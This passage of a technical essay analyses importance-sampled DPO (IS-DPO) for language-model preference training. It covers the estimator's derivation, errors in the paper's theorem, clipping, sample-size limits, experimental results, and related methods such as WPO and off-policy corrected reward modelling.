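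The estimate is unbiased if Q gives some probability to every response for which P(y) · f(y) is not zero. If the reference model never answered B, reweighting its A answers could not give any information about B. If Q gives some probability to every response for which P(y) is not zero, the weights average exactly 1 under Q, since Σ Q · (P/Q) = Σ P = 1.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides each weight by the sum of all the weights in the sample. This keeps the total weight constant whatever the individual ratios are, but adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. IS-DAAs use importance sampling without this normalisation.

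### The IS-DAA objective

Nguyen and colleagues start from the loss that online DPO would use, with both responses in each pair drawn from the current policy. For one prompt, this loss is a sum over all possible pairs, in which each pair's loss counts in proportion to π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x). Multiplying and dividing by π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x) turns it into an average over pairs from the reference model:

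L_IS = E_ref[ w · g(z) ], where w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The stored labels remain usable because a rater's choice between two texts does not depend on which model wrote them. Each ratio covers a whole response, so it is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. The weight is computed from the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so the method adds almost no computation to training. The formula assumes that the reference model wrote the stored responses, so the denominator is wrong for data from other models.

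The logarithm of the weight is the sum of the pair's two log-ratios, ℓ_w + ℓ_l, whereas the DAA loss depends only on their difference. The weight therefore brings in the one quantity about a pair that the loss ignores. Three policies with the same gap of 10 nats, and so the same DPO loss, show the effect:

| Change in preferred log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Weight |
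|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | 1 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | −15 | 0.313 | 0.000000002 |

At the start of training every weight is 1, so IS-DPO takes the same step as DPO. The weight stays at 1 if the policy then widens the gap between the two responses by raising the log-probability of the preferred one as much as it lowers that of the rejected one. If the policy instead widens the gap by lowering both, as in likelihood displacement, the weight soon falls towards zero and the pair contributes little to the loss.

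This limits IS-DPO's updates in a way that does not depend on β. Suppose the preferred response's probability stays constant while the rejected one's falls. At β = 0.01, DPO's gradient coefficient is still about 95% of its initial value when the gap reaches 10 nats, because z is only 0.1. IS-DPO multiplies that coefficient by 0.00005. This limit should matter most when β is small, which is where Nguyen and colleagues report the clearest benefit.

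The importance weight w can also slow training when nothing is wrong, because the reference model's responses become less likely on average even in successful training. Log w then averages −2 · KL(π_ref‖π) over pairs of those responses.

### What the theorem establishes

Nguyen and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that the policy and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. One part states that the weighted loss on reference-model pairs is an unbiased estimate of the online loss. The other states that the gradient of the weighted squared term equals the gradient of the KL divergence, but by the calculation above it is twice that gradient. The proof loses the factor of two where it merges the contributions of the two responses. The direction of the gradient is still right, so the error affects only the stated strength of the penalty.

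Language models formally meet the support assumption because they give every sequence of tokens some probability. But the theorem concerns averages over everything the reference model could write, while training uses a finite sample. If the average depends on samples that almost never occur, an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value nearly every time.

The gradient in the theorem also treats the weight as a constant. Richter and colleagues note the same restriction on their own result, where the sampling distribution must stay fixed during differentiation and can be set equal to the trained distribution only afterwards. In code, a stop-gradient instruction has this effect.

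A case with two responses shows how much depends on this detail. The reference model gives each of them 50%, and the policy gives one of them probability p:

| p | KL divergence | Squared term, averaged over the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

As the policy collapses onto a single response, the KL divergence keeps rising, but the squared term starts to fall because the policy rarely produces the other response. If gradients passed through the weight, training could reduce the penalty by collapsing the policy further. With the weight held constant, the update still pushes the policy back towards 50%.

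With a finite dataset, allowing gradients through the weight would create a worse shortcut, because the loss is a sum of w · g(z) over stored pairs and the policy could bring it close to zero by making every stored response unlikely. In the earlier example, B beats A and C never appears in the data. The policy that moved most of its probability to C and the policy that preserved the pair's total both had a DPO loss of 0.405. The first has a weight of 0.125 and a weighted loss of 0.051, while the second has a weight of 0.98 and a weighted loss of 0.397. Minimising the weighted loss directly would therefore favour the first policy. The objective as Nguyen and colleagues print it does not mark the weight as constant, so anyone implementing it has to block gradients through the weight themselves.

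Because the weight is held constant, importance sampling does not change DPO's ideal solution. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair, DPO's loss is lowest when each log-ratio gap equals the true reward difference divided by β. That policy fits every pair at once, so the weighted update is also zero there, whatever the weights. When the policy cannot fit every pair or the data are limited, importance sampling changes which errors training corrects by giving more weight to responses the policy is likely to generate.

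### A four-action example

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the correction with a bandit problem, in which a policy picks one of four actions and receives a fixed reward. The actions play the part of four possible responses to one prompt. At β = 0.1, the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective gives the optimal policy below:

| Action | Reward | Reference model | Optimal policy | Ratio |
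|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.967 | 9.7 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

Nguyen and colleagues trained policies towards the optimum for values of β between 0.05 and 1. For each one, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of the KL divergence and the gradient of the squared term. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Without importance weights, the similarity was high when β was large, but it dropped quickly as β fell and could become negative. With them, it stayed high across the whole range of β.

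The similarity without weights is 0.91 at β = 1 and −0.04 at β = 0.1, calculated exactly at the optimal policy with one adjustable score per action. At β = 0.1, a KL penalty would shift probability from a₁ back to a₀, which the reference model prefers. The unweighted squared term would lower the probability of both and raise that of a₂ and a₃, the two actions with no reward. With weights, the similarity is exactly 1, as the theorem requires. The experiment confirms the algebra in a problem small enough for every action to appear in the data.

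The same example shows where the weight goes once the policy has moved:

| Pair drawn from the reference model | Share of samples | Weight per pair | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ twice | 1% | 94 | 93.6% |
| Any other action twice | 35% | 0.004 or less | 0.1% |
| a₀ and a₁ | 10% | 0.63 | 6.3% |
| Any other two different actions | 54% | 0.004 or less | 0.04% |

A pair with the same action twice has a gap of zero whatever the policy does, so it provides no training signal. Pairs of different actions make up 64% of the samples but only about 6% of the total weight. The policy at this point is optimal, so the average update is zero with or without weights. But if the policy moved away from the optimum, weighting would make the correction much weaker. Pairs involving a₂ or a₃ would have almost no influence, because the policy hardly ever chooses those actions.

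Fresh samples would produce the same fading, because a policy that picks a₁ 97% of the time would mostly generate pairs of a₁ with itself. Long responses are different, since a language model almost never writes the same one twice. The pairs that should receive high weight then consist of two different responses to which the policy assigns high probability, and the stored data may not contain any.

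### How much data remains useful?

The usual measure is the effective sample size, which estimates how many samples from the target would be as informative as the weighted ones. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives it as

N_eff = N / (1 + Var(w))

Because the weights average 1, the denominator equals the average of w² over the proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects this average to the χ²-divergence. Like the KL divergence, the χ²-divergence measures the distance between two distributions, but it penalises large ratios much more heavily. In the four-action example, the average of w² for a single response is 9.4, so the effective fraction is about 11%. The weight for a pair is the product of two independent ratios, so the effective fraction for pairs is the square of this, about 1%.

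For language models, the calculation needs an assumption about how the ratios vary. The log-ratio of a single long response, log w, is a sum of many token-level terms, so a reasonable first guess is that it is normally distributed with variance v over the reference model's samples.

- For the weights to average 1, the mean of log w must be −v/2.
- The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then v/2.
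- The average of w² is e^v, or exp(2 · KL).

The effective fraction per response is therefore exp(−2 · KL), which is 14% at 1 nat and 0.005% at 5 nats. Nguyen and colleagues report that IS-DPO settled at √KL ≈ 5.5 on TL;DR, a divergence of about 30 nats. At that divergence, the effective fraction is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷ per response, and the fraction per pair is the square of that.

These figures could be too pessimistic. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that the standard formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to justify even as a rough guide. The log-normal assumption can also be far off. In the four-action example, where the KL divergence is 2.1, it predicts an effective fraction of 1.5%, but the actual fraction is 11%. No ratio in that example can exceed 10, because the reference model gives every action a probability of at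 least 10%, whereas a log-normal distribution has no upper limit.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in many settings roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. They also showed that calculations based on the variance can greatly overstate the number needed. At 30.25 nats, exp(KL) is about 10¹³ single responses. The divergence doubles for pairs, so about 2 × 10²⁶ pairs are needed. A dataset of 92,000 pairs, the size of TL;DR, is large enough only up to a KL divergence of about 5.7 nats per response, or √KL ≈ 2.4.

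The threshold also gives only the rough scale of the sample size needed, and reaching it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds for rare events, in which a sample size of exp(KL + t) gives an error bound that includes the term e^(−t/4). Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 10,000 times exp(KL) samples, although Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their upper bounds may be loose.

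Whichever count one uses, the stored pairs can represent the policy's own output only while the policy is close to the reference model. At that range, the squared term resembles a KL penalty fairly well even without the weights. The correction becomes unreliable when the policy is farther away, which is where DPO needs it most.

### Clipping

A single pair with a very large weight can also dominate an update and destabilise training, so Nguyen and colleagues clip the weights. The arXiv version of their paper prints the formula as max(w, ε), which would raise small weights to ε and leave large ones unchanged. It should read min(w, ε), which caps large weights at ε. The published NeurIPS abstract describes clipping "to a maximum value", and for the method they cite Elvira and Martino, whose formula is min(w, τ) for a threshold τ. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that too large an ε lets a few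 heavily weighted samples dominate, which raising a floor could not cause.

A setting of log ε = 1, which caps the weight at about 2.7, worked best in their tests. A floor at that value would have given every pair at least that weight and removed the fading they observed.

*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes the usual trade-off, in which clipping reduces variance but increases bias. It defends using clipped weights in training because they still push in a useful direction and because clipping becomes extremely rare near the optimum. In that method, training moves the proposal towards the target, so the weights become more even. In IS-DPO, the proposal is a fixed dataset and the target is a policy that moves away from it during training, so the weights become more uneven.

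The log-normal model shows how much capping the weights at 2.7 lowers their average. Without the cap, the weights would average 1 over all possible pairs at every distance.

| KL divergence per response | √KL | Effective fraction per response | Pairs needed, exp(2 · KL) | Average pair weight after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 0.04 |
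| 10 | 3.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.003 |
| 30.25 | 5.5 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

At 5 nats, clipping already discards 96% of the weight, nearly all of it from rare pairs with enormous ratios, whose responses the drifted policy would be likely to generate. The remaining loss is ordinary DPO on the stored pairs, with each pair weighted less as the policy becomes less likely to generate its responses, rather than a slightly biased version of the online loss. More data would not fix this, because the expected clipped average under a fixed cap does not depend on sample size.

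The change is not visible in the four-action example, because a cap of 2.7 lowers the weight of only one pair, a₁ with itself, and that pair has no influence on training.

### Does the method stop by itself?

Importance sampling is biased when the policy gives probability to responses outside the reference model's support, because the average leaves those responses out. Nguyen and colleagues call this bias "a blessing in disguise", because the policy then learns only from responses within the support and avoids extrapolating. They also observed that the average ratio π/π_ref fell during training. In their explanation, fewer and fewer samples contribute to the updates, which stops training early without an evaluation set.

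The support argument does not literally apply to language models, because the reference model gives every response some probability. Taking "support" to mean the set of stored responses does not fix the argument, since ordinary DPO also computes its updates only on stored responses and still over-optimises. Those updates change the probabilities of other responses through shared parameters, and a weight on the pair can reduce that effect only in proportion to the weight.

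The derivation also does not account for the early stopping. Nguyen and colleagues rewrite the weighted loss as an average over a restricted policy, whose probabilities they rescale to sum to one within the support. This rescaling removes a factor equal to the square of the probability that the policy still gives to the supported responses. If that probability drops to 10%, the true updates shrink to 1% of what the rescaled version implies. Early stopping depends entirely on this shrinking, which is missing from the rewritten loss.

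The average ratio over everything the reference model could write is always exactly 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved their lower bound on the sample size by estimating the constant function 1, for which the importance-sampling estimate is the average weight. When the sample is too small, that estimate usually falls well short of 1. The average ratio on stored responses is therefore expected to fall once the data no longer represent the policy, though a mismatch between the reference model and the data-collecting policy could contribute. Early stopping of this kind begins at the point where the theorem's guarantee is no longer useful.

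Stopping can still help, because a weight that tends to zero removes DPO's pressure to keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. In the Pythia-410M runs described earlier, log-probability fell by an average of 11.9 nats for preferred responses and 26.4 for rejected ones. A pair with those drops would have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and IS-DPO would have stopped training on it long before the drops became that large.

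But the weight falls in the same way as the policy moves away from the stored responses, whether it moves to better answers that the data lack or to gibberish. Unlike a KL penalty, the weight cannot bring the policy back. In the example with A, B and C, the displaced policy's weight of 0.125 reduces the pressure from the stored pair to an eighth, but no stored pair contains C, so nothing lowers C's probability.

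Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW, which complicates the account further because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every importance weight shrank a thousandfold permanently, AdamW would gradually scale the updates back up. With its usual settings this takes on the order of 1,000 steps, while one pass through 92,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 1,400 steps. Shrinking importance weights could therefore slow a two-epoch run without stopping it. The learning rate also declined on a cosine schedule, which slows any method towards the end. The competing methods followed the same schedule and some still deteriorated, so the schedule alone cannot explain IS-DPO's stability.

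The log-normal model predicts that clipped weights would average 0.3% of their initial value by √KL ≈ 3.2, yet IS-DPO reached 5.5, which suggests that something kept the updates going. AdamW's rescaling could account for some of the extra movement. The ratios on stored responses may also have fallen less than the model assumes, since the KL divergence depends on the responses the policy generates rather than the stored ones used to compute the weights.

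Self-normalising the weights would test whether the method helps because it favours the pairs closest to the policy or because its updates fade. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps their total constant, so updates would still favour those pairs but would no longer fade. If over-optimisation returned, the fading was responsible for the benefit, and a simpler rule for reducing the learning rate might work as well. If it did not return, the choice of pairs matters in its own right. The effective sample size would be a poor guide in this test. When all the stored ratios are tiny but similar, the effective sample size computed from self-normalised weights is nearly the full sample size, even though the responses that matter are missing. The average unclipped ratio is more informative because its correct value is known to be 1.

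## How well did importance sampling work in experiments?

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, IS-DPO avoided the late fall in quality seen with DPO on summarisation. It also led, mostly by small margins, on three of four measures of dialogue and general instruction following. But they trained policies from only one model, Llama-3.2-3B. They derive the weights for the whole family of DAAs and name IPO as a second case, but report results only for DPO. No other group appears to have published a replication as of December 2026.

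### Summarisation with a gold reward model

The main test followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design and used Reddit posts from TL;DR. Nguyen and colleagues built their gold model from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on human preferences from TL;DR and HH. Its validation accuracy was 75.2%. They used it to label the policies' training pairs and later to judge the policies' summaries.

The experiments compared IS-DPO with ordinary DPO and three modified methods: DPO with a length penalty, RPO (which adds a supervised loss) and χPO (which penalises drift more heavily). A policy was trained with each method for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Each policy then wrote two summaries for each of 512 held-out posts. The win rate was the share of these summaries that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's preferred summary.

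At β = 0.01, DPO, RPO and length-penalised DPO all over-optimised. Their performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as their KL divergence kept rising. With 92,000 pairs in batches of 64, the peak came at roughly 430 to 570 steps. The learning-rate warm-up is unlikely to have caused the peak, because it ended at step 100, whereas in the Pythia experiments it ended just before the peak.

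IS-DPO improved or stayed level into the second epoch, at a much lower KL divergence than the methods that declined. χPO, which does not use importance sampling, also avoided over-optimisation at this β.

At β = 0.1, IS-DPO drifted further from the reference model than the other methods and had a higher win rate. If the weights only strengthened the KL penalty, they should have reduced drift at this setting too. The extra drift may occur because a pair whose responses have become more likely can have a weight of up to 2.7, which makes its update larger than in DPO.

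Nguyen and colleagues report that IS-DPO had the highest average win rates across the values of β, and that its training settled at √KL ≈ 5.5. It drifted less from the reference model than DPO did when β was small and more when β was large, so its final distance from that model probably depends less on β than DPO's does, which would save developers some tuning.

The cap on the weights needs tuning. Nguyen and colleagues trained policies with several caps and three random seeds. Higher caps allowed more drift and gave better win rates, with the most drift and the highest win rate, about 92%, at log ε = 1.0. The researchers interpret this as the usual trade-off between bias and variance.

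A simpler possible explanation is that the cap mainly determines how far the policy moves before its updates fade, so the lower caps stopped it too early. Nguyen and colleagues say that IS-DPO stops at a suitable point without an evaluation set, but they identified the best cap by comparing win rates. A developer with a new model or dataset might have to do the same.

The same gold model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so a policy can score higher by learning that model's quirks, and the 92% does not measure how often people would prefer its summaries. The sampling settings may also have hidden some damage. Nguyen and colleagues generated these summaries at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which makes a policy's occasional bad responses rarer.

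### Dialogue and general instructions

For the other tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained each method for one epoch at β = 0.05, on either HH or UltraFeedback. They used a reward model and a GPT-4 judge to compare the HH policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. They evaluated the UltraFeedback policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge model scores out of 10.

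| Method | HH win rate, reward model | HH win rate, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.77% ± 0.5 | 71.1% ± 0.6 | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.50% ± 0.4 | 66.5% ± 0.4 | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.85% ± 0.8 | 58.0% ± 1.0 | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.25% ± 1.5 | 67.2% ± 1.4 | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.60% ± 0.6 | 74.0% ± 0.9 | 6.33% | 5.44 |

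The "GPT-4" judge was in fact gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

IS-DPO's clearest result is on HH, where it beat DPO by about 3 points with both judges. This lead is large compared with the ± figures, which are standard deviations over three training runs, but those figures probably leave out most of the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. The GPT-4 test used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 72% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Comparing the methods on the same prompts would cancel part of that error, but a lead of 2.9 points is still modest evidence that IS-DPO is better.

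Length-penalised DPO ranked second when the reward model was the judge but last when gpt-4o-mini was. A preference for long answers in gpt-4o-mini could explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues do not report response lengths, so it is unclear whether IS-DPO also benefited from such a bias. However, IS-DPO ranked first with both judges, which makes length a less likely explanation for its lead. Nguyen and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini only which response was more helpful, although HH also contains comparisons about harmlessness. A policy that had learned to refuse harmful requests could therefore have scored lower for refusing.

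On AlpacaEval 2.0, χPO led IS-DPO by 0.52 points, and IS-DPO led DPO by the same amount. With 805 prompts, 0.52 points is about four responses, and the standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points. On MT-Bench, IS-DPO led DPO by 0.05 on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and colleagues give no error bars for either benchmark. χPO had the best AlpacaEval result but the worst MT-Bench score, which is another reason not to rank the methods by these figures.

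Small gaps between DAAs are hard to interpret. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a 2026 conference paper that compared popular DAAs in one controlled framework, points out that researchers usually test them with different training recipes, which hides the effect of each design choice. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every method the same starting model, learning rate and β. But the same β restrains different methods to different degrees, and IS-DPO had an extra setting to tune.

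These tests also provide little evidence about over-optimisation. The table contains only final scores, at a moderate β and after one epoch, so it does not show whether DPO had passed its peak.

### Stored responses from other models

The importance weights are correct only if the reference model generated the stored responses. The UltraFeedback responses instead come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, as Barla and colleagues note. The HH responses also come from other models. For TL;DR, Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the gold model labelled summaries from the reference model or summaries already in the dataset.

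Suppose another model wrote a response with a log-probability of −60, and the reference model gives the same response a log-probability of −150. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model and would almost never write this response, so the correct weight would be e^(−90). IS-DPO gives it a weight of 1, because its weight measures only how much the policy's probability for the response has changed since the start of training.

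Nguyen and colleagues may have narrowed the mismatch for HH by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. They describe the fine-tuning data for TL;DR and HH but not for UltraFeedback, so the mismatch is probably largest there. The UltraFeedback results cannot confirm that IS-DPO approximates online training. Any real gain on UltraFeedback would have to come from something else, such as smaller updates on pairs whose responses have become unlikely.

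### The printed KL formula

The horizontal axis of the summarisation results depends on an estimate of the KL divergence, and the paper's appendix gives the wrong formula for it. For responses sampled from the policy, it prints the average of

log(π/π_ref) + (π/π_ref − 1)

and cites a 2020 note by John Schulman. The last ratio should be the other way up:

log(π/π_ref) + (π_ref/π − 1)

In the correct version, the added term is meant to reduce noise and averages to zero, because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. In the printed version, the added term averages to the χ²-divergence, so the formula estimates the KL divergence plus the χ²-divergence. For the optimal policy in the four-action example, the printed formula would give about 10.5, while the true KL divergence is 2.1 nats.

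If the error were also in the code, a plotted √KL of 5.5 would mean a true divergence of at most 3.3 nats rather than 30, because the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses is at least e^KL. Representing the policy's output at that distance would take roughly 800 stored pairs rather than 10²⁶, which would largely remove the strongest theoretical objection to IS-DPO.

A misprint in the formula is more likely. As printed, it would let a single response with a log-ratio of 10 nats add about 22,000 to the sum, so a few such responses would dominate the average and make a steady plateau hard to obtain.

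### Would a larger β or an earlier stop work as well?

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty acted only like early stopping. If the same were true of DPO, a larger β or an earlier stop could prevent the decline but would not raise DPO's peak. Importance sampling would be more useful than either if it levelled off above that peak.

IS-DPO achieved a better win rate than DPO at β = 0.1, the tightest constraint tested, which is some evidence that importance sampling helps even when DPO is tightly constrained. But Nguyen and colleagues did not try a larger β or test DPO with a stopping rule. They also do not tabulate results for each method's best checkpoint, which would be the fairest comparison.

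Stopping DPO after 40% of the first epoch would have avoided most of the decline in the summarisation runs and saved 80% of the training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the best point varied widely between the earlier experiments.

Scores on stored pairs do not help to find the right time to stop DPO training, as *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on HH. As the DPO policy drifted, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. Before the decline, however, DPO had higher win rates than a policy trained by reinforcement learning at a similar KL divergence. A DPO run stopped at the right time could therefore be a strong competitor to IS-DPO.

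No single value of β works everywhere. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO performed relatively well only at β = 0.01, and that other settings made it much worse, sometimes worse than the model before preference training. But in the summarisation runs of Nguyen and colleagues, 0.01 was the setting where DPO deteriorated. The best β evidently depends on the rest of the training recipe, so a method less sensitive to β could be useful even if it never beat a well-tuned DPO run.

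A lower or faster-decaying learning rate might also shrink updates over training as IS-DPO does, but Nguyen and colleagues used the same schedule in every run, with a peak of 10⁻⁶, so their experiments don't test this. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) attributes the stability of offline preference training to the interaction of learning rate, margin and model capacity. It concludes that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation.

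Later publications have not answered these questions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 with a revised abstract that makes the same experimental claims. The notes accompanying the code still list only Llama-3.2-3B and the same two groups of experiments. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test larger models. A November 2026 paper by He and colleagues compares their method with DPO, IPO, SimPO and four reinforcement learning algorithms, but not with IS-DPO.

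## What other ways are there to weight the preference data?

The importance weights of Nguyen and colleagues are wrong when a model other than the reference model wrote the stored responses, as in much public preference data. The correct denominator is then the response's probability under the model that wrote it, which is often unknown. Several other methods weight preference data without that probability, though some of them correct for something other than the policy's drift.

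### The unknown denominator

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used a pool of 17 models to answer about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt they drew four different models at random and gave each one a randomly chosen principle to follow, for instance about honesty. The probability that this procedure produces a response y is an average over the pool:

μ(y|x) = (1/17) · Σ_m Σ_c p(c) · π_m(y|x, c)

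where m runs over the models and c over the principles. Anyone who knows which model wrote a response, and under which principle, can use that model's probability alone. For the 14 open models this is expensive but possible. The other three are GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and Bard, whose owners do not let outsiders compute the probability of an arbitrary text. With random draws, about 58% of prompts have an answer from at least one of the three.

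The way researchers form pairs also complicates the weighting. The formula for IS-DAAs assumes that the two responses come independently from one distribution. In UltraFeedback they always come from different models, and Barla and colleagues, for example, took the highest-scoring of the four answers as the preferred response. A correct weight would also have to account for that selection.

### WPO: leaving the denominator out

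Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) uses only the numerator of the importance ratio. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment in which the current policy generates pairs of responses and a researcher keeps only the pairs already in the dataset, since those have labels. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x). In practice the policy would almost never reproduce a stored pair, so WPO instead multiplies the pair's loss by a weight based on that probability.

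The probability of a whole response is too small to use directly, and it shrinks with length. WPO therefore takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

w(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ_t log π(y_t|x, y_<t) )

L_WPO = −E[ w(y_w) · w(y_l) · log σ(z) ]

Here y_t is the response's t-th token and y_<t is the text before it. As in IS-DPO, training has to treat the weights as constants.

This weight still depends on how predictable the text is, because at an open-ended point in a response, even a token the policy sampled may have a low probability. Zhou and colleagues propose two calibrations, which divide each token's probability by a typical value for that position. Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Greedy alignment divides by the highest probability, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Sampled alignment divides by the average probability of a token drawn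 from the policy, 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, which gives 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. With sampled alignment, a response the policy would plausibly have written has a weight close to 1, whatever the prompt.

WPO differs from IS-DPO from the first training step, when IS-DPO's weights are all 1. If two stored responses of 100 tokens each have log-probabilities of −60 and −150 under the policy, WPO gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.22 before calibration. It therefore gives less weight to text the policy is unlikely to produce, as a correction for data from other models should, but the reduction is mild.

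On AlpacaEval 2, WPO beat DPO by up to 5.6 percentage points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a mixture of stored and freshly sampled responses, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. WPO needs almost no more computation than DPO, which already computes the log-probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also reported lower scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

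Most of WPO's gain came from the weight on the rejected response. That fits the squeezing effect, since WPO weakens the updates that lower the probability of already unlikely responses. Gradient gating uses the same geometric mean, but applies it only to the rejected response and cuts the update off more sharply.

### Does WPO correct for drift?

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that WPO is a correct importance-sampling method only if the model that generated the data gave every response the same probability. Otherwise, the responses that model favoured count too heavily, because they appear often in the data and may also receive high weights.

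Suppose the data-collecting policy and the current policy both answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The importance weights are then all 1, because no correction is necessary. Weighting by the current policy's probabilities instead makes 80 stored As count as 80 × 0.8 = 64 and 20 stored Bs count as 20 × 0.2 = 4, which raises A's share from 80% to 94%. The same weights would have given the right proportions, 40 to 10, if the data had contained 50 of each. Length normalisation takes the practical version of WPO further from the formula, because it replaces each response's probability with a root of it.

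Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO may be a reasonable choice when the policy that collected the data is unknown. In their experiments, WPO's win rate was 1.0 to 3.3 points above DPO's in three of six comparisons and 0.3 to 3.1 points below it in the other three, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. Only one of the six comparisons used more than one random seed.

WPO was designed for a different setting from these experiments, in which the fine-tuned starting model had written all the responses. The experiments still bear on over-optimisation, because both DPO and WPO got worse when trained on the full dataset. Ackermann and colleagues therefore stopped their summarisation runs after 100,000 samples, about a third of the 278,496 available pairs. They suggest that the two methods may have overfitted to the training prompts, but did not test this.

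Zhou and colleagues had examined over-optimisation in a five-epoch experiment. A later test outside text generation is consistent with the results of Ackermann and colleagues. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, to prefer recordings of human speakers to its own output. The preferred examples therefore came from outside the model, as in WPO's intended use. The table shows the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, on two test sets.

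| Method | LibriTTS, β = 0.1 | LibriTTS, β = 0.01 | SEED TTS Eval, β = 0.1 | SEED TTS Eval, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | 6.33% | 63.02% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% | 6.58% | 49.08% |

Before preference training, the model's error rate on LibriTTS was 3.87%, so both methods made its speech less intelligible even at the larger β. At β = 0.01, WPO limited the damage only slightly. It also didn't prevent likelihood displacement. At β = 0.1, the log-likelihood of the recordings fell by an average of 0.35 nats per token under DPO and 0.30 under WPO, and none of the tested recordings became more likely under either method.

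IS-DPO appears to stop training but WPO does not, probably because WPO normalises its weights by length. The falls in log-probability in the Pythia-410M runs would reduce an IS-DPO weight almost to zero. If both responses were 100 tokens long, the same falls would leave the uncalibrated WPO weight at 68% of its starting value.

Larger falls in likelihood do eventually shrink the WPO weight. At β = 0.01, Vu and colleagues measured an average drop of 8.4 nats per token in the likelihood of the original model's outputs. A drop of that size reduces a length-normalised weight by a factor of about 4,600, but by then the model had already degraded.

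### Correcting a separate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weights to ordinary RLHF. They argue that a reward model of limited capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, so training fits it to the responses of the fine-tuned model that generated the data. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, different reward model parameters would fit better, and training on more data from the original model would not produce them. If the reward model could represent true preferences exactly, the weights would make no difference with unlimited data, as is also the case for DPO.

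Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), alternates between two stages:

1. Train the reward model on the stored pairs, weighting each pair by the product of its two probability ratios, current policy over fine-tuned model. In the first round, all the weights are 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to where it was at the start of the round.

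The weights have the same form as in IS-DPO, but small weights do not shrink the policy's updates, because the policy keeps generating responses for the reward model to score while the KL penalty constrains it. The method needs no new labels.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the corrected reward model's excess loss. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs N grows, but it is proportional to W, the largest possible weight. One part of it is a constant times W/√N, so N must grow as W² to keep that part fixed. If each ratio can reach e^10, W is e^20 and the data must grow by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, but it has the same weakness as the earlier sample-size calculations for IS-DPO.

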